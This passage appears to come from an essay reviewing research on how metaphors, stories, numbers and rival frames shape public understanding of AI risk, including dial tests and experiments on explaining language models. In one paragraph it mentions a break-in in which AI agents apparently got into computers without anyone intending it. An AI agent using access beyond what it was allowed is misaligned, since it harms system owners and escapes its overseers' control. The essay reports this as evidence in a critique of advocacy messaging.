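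Trippenbach and colleagues explain that people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so publicity about a teenager's suicide after talking to a chatbot makes such deaths seem more common than they may be. They recommend vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be". They hope public pressure over these harms will lead to testing and audits that also guard against catastrophe. A campaign that followed this advice could win support for sound rules while giving its audience a worse idea of how often the harms occur.

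The dial tests that Engagious ran in July and August 2026 are a more complicated case. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a message. The first script's case for fearing catastrophic risks was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard of. They now found catastrophic risks plausible, and many were horrified.

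These people learned something true, and an actual event is better evidence than a chief executive's opinion. But Engagious measured how people responded to the script, not whether they understood what had happened. They could have come away knowing that AI agents can break into computers without anyone intending it, or believing that the agents wanted to escape. Asking a few factual questions would have shown which. The second script also differed in other ways, such as by admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the new story may not be the only reason it did better.

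Another change to the script shows how testing for appeal can lead away from the facts. The claim that AI is making people dumber tested badly, because people who used AI didn't think it had happened to them. Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Researchers can test whether using AI weakens people's thinking, but it is much less clear what would count as evidence that AI is dehumanizing.

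### Explaining how AI works

Of the possible remedies for misleading metaphors, explaining how AI works has the best evidence from research on AI. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch no video or one of three videos of about five minutes. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as companions. All three had the same introduction, conclusion and account of how the models learn from data.

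The companion video made people more inclined to attribute mental abilities, such as having intentions, to language models. Its viewers gave an average rating of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The machine video did not noticeably lower these ratings, perhaps because people who saw no video already gave low ratings.

Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings, with confidence rising from 4.47 to 4.95 on another seven-point scale. This added confidence may not reflect greater accuracy, since people who watched the companion video gave different answers from those who watched the machine video, and they can't all have been closer to the truth. The machine and tool videos also made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted, but the experiment did not test whether they could.

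A second experiment, with 604 people, came closer to measuring whether an explanation helps. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one response said that divers could visit a sunken city and then that the authorities had banned diving there.

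People agreed with Theta about 85 percent of the time when its response was consistent and 62 percent when it was not. Among those who had watched the machine video, agreement with inconsistent responses fell to 57 percent. Understanding a little about how a language model works seems to have made them warier of answers that didn't make sense.

This is encouraging, but being warier doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. Theta's self-contradictory responses were right as often as they were wrong, so rejecting more of them wouldn't by itself help anyone answer correctly. No video changed how much people relied on Theta overall. Participants agreed with about 71 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones, so they got roughly 45 percent of the questions right, slightly worse than chance. A five-minute lesson on how language models work can't supply the facts a person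 needs to spot a plausible mistake.

Using the system may itself correct misleading impressions. Among people who had watched the companion or tool video, those who answered the questions with Theta first credited language models with less reasoning and knowledge. But Theta was wrong half the time, and practice with a much more accurate system could have the opposite effect.

Brief explanations may also have less effect on people who already know the subject. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), short readings did not significantly change AI experts' beliefs about risk.

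Stories can also help people notice possible harms they would otherwise overlook. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. People in the control group mostly mentioned worse health, loss of services and invasions of privacy. Those who read stories named a wider range, and those who also discussed them named the widest. On the study's measure of diversity, the three groups' answers were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 types, respectively. A longer list could help an official who might otherwise miss an option, but it may also include very unlikely harms.

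### Numbers, limits and rival frames

Giving people numbers might help correct a vivid comparison, though it may not be enough. Someone who hears that AI is a burglar could also be told that attackers use about one in a hundred recorded software flaws. But the report in the original crime experiment also included figures, and the choice between "beast" and "virus" still seemed to make a difference. Numbers about AI also go out of date quickly. Someone who learned at the end of 2025 that AI scored 40 percent on FrontierMath would have been badly misinformed nine months later, unless they also knew how fast the score was rising.

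Researchers have mostly tested numbers about AI in a narrower setting, where people decide how much to rely on a particular system. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which telling people how accurate a system was could make them rely on it more, and others in which expressions of uncertainty made them rely on it less. Either change could be an improvement, depending on how reliable the system is.

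Another remedy is to say where a metaphor fails. Spiro and colleagues reported that medical students kept some of their errors even after such warnings. For AI, the nearest equivalent is FrameWorks's statement that AI lacks human awareness, which denies one implication of the name "artificial intelligence". FrameWorks's first experiment was well designed to test the statement's effect, because each message appeared both with and without it. However, the published results don't compare everyone who read the statement with everyone who didn't, though each group would have had more than 600 people.

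FrameWorks's evidence comes from a pilot survey of 250 people, who answered the same questions before and after reading one of five definitions. Their understanding improved on average, and one of the two most effective definitions contained the statement about awareness. But the survey had no comparison group that answered twice without reading a definition. FrameWorks also warns that denying that AI is human might strengthen the belief that it is objective and free of error.

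Finally, a writer could present rival frames together. In experiments published in 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that hearing two strong frames on opposite sides of an issue tended to leave people close to the view they would have held without either. When people heard a strong frame and a weak one, the strong one usually had more influence, however often they heard the weak one.

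*Lost Before Translation* (2026), which adapts the two researchers' approach, treats a frame as strong if it appeals to something people already think of, which has little to do with whether the frame is true. In a debate about free speech on campus, for example, freedom and physical safety are strong frames because most people mention them without prompting. A consideration that requires people to follow a chain of causes makes a weak frame, even if it is valid.

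No experiment described here compares people who heard one metaphor for AI with people who heard two rival ones. The University of Maryland survey gave everyone arguments for and against regulation, and Engagious tested both an optimistic and a cautionary script, but neither measured whether hearing both sides left people better informed. Hearing both sides might not be enough, because many of the most useful facts about AI and security involve a chain of causes and so would make weak frames. Someone who hears AI compared to both a burglar and an inspector might form a balanced opinion and still not realise that publishing a patch can put people who haven't installed it in greater danger.
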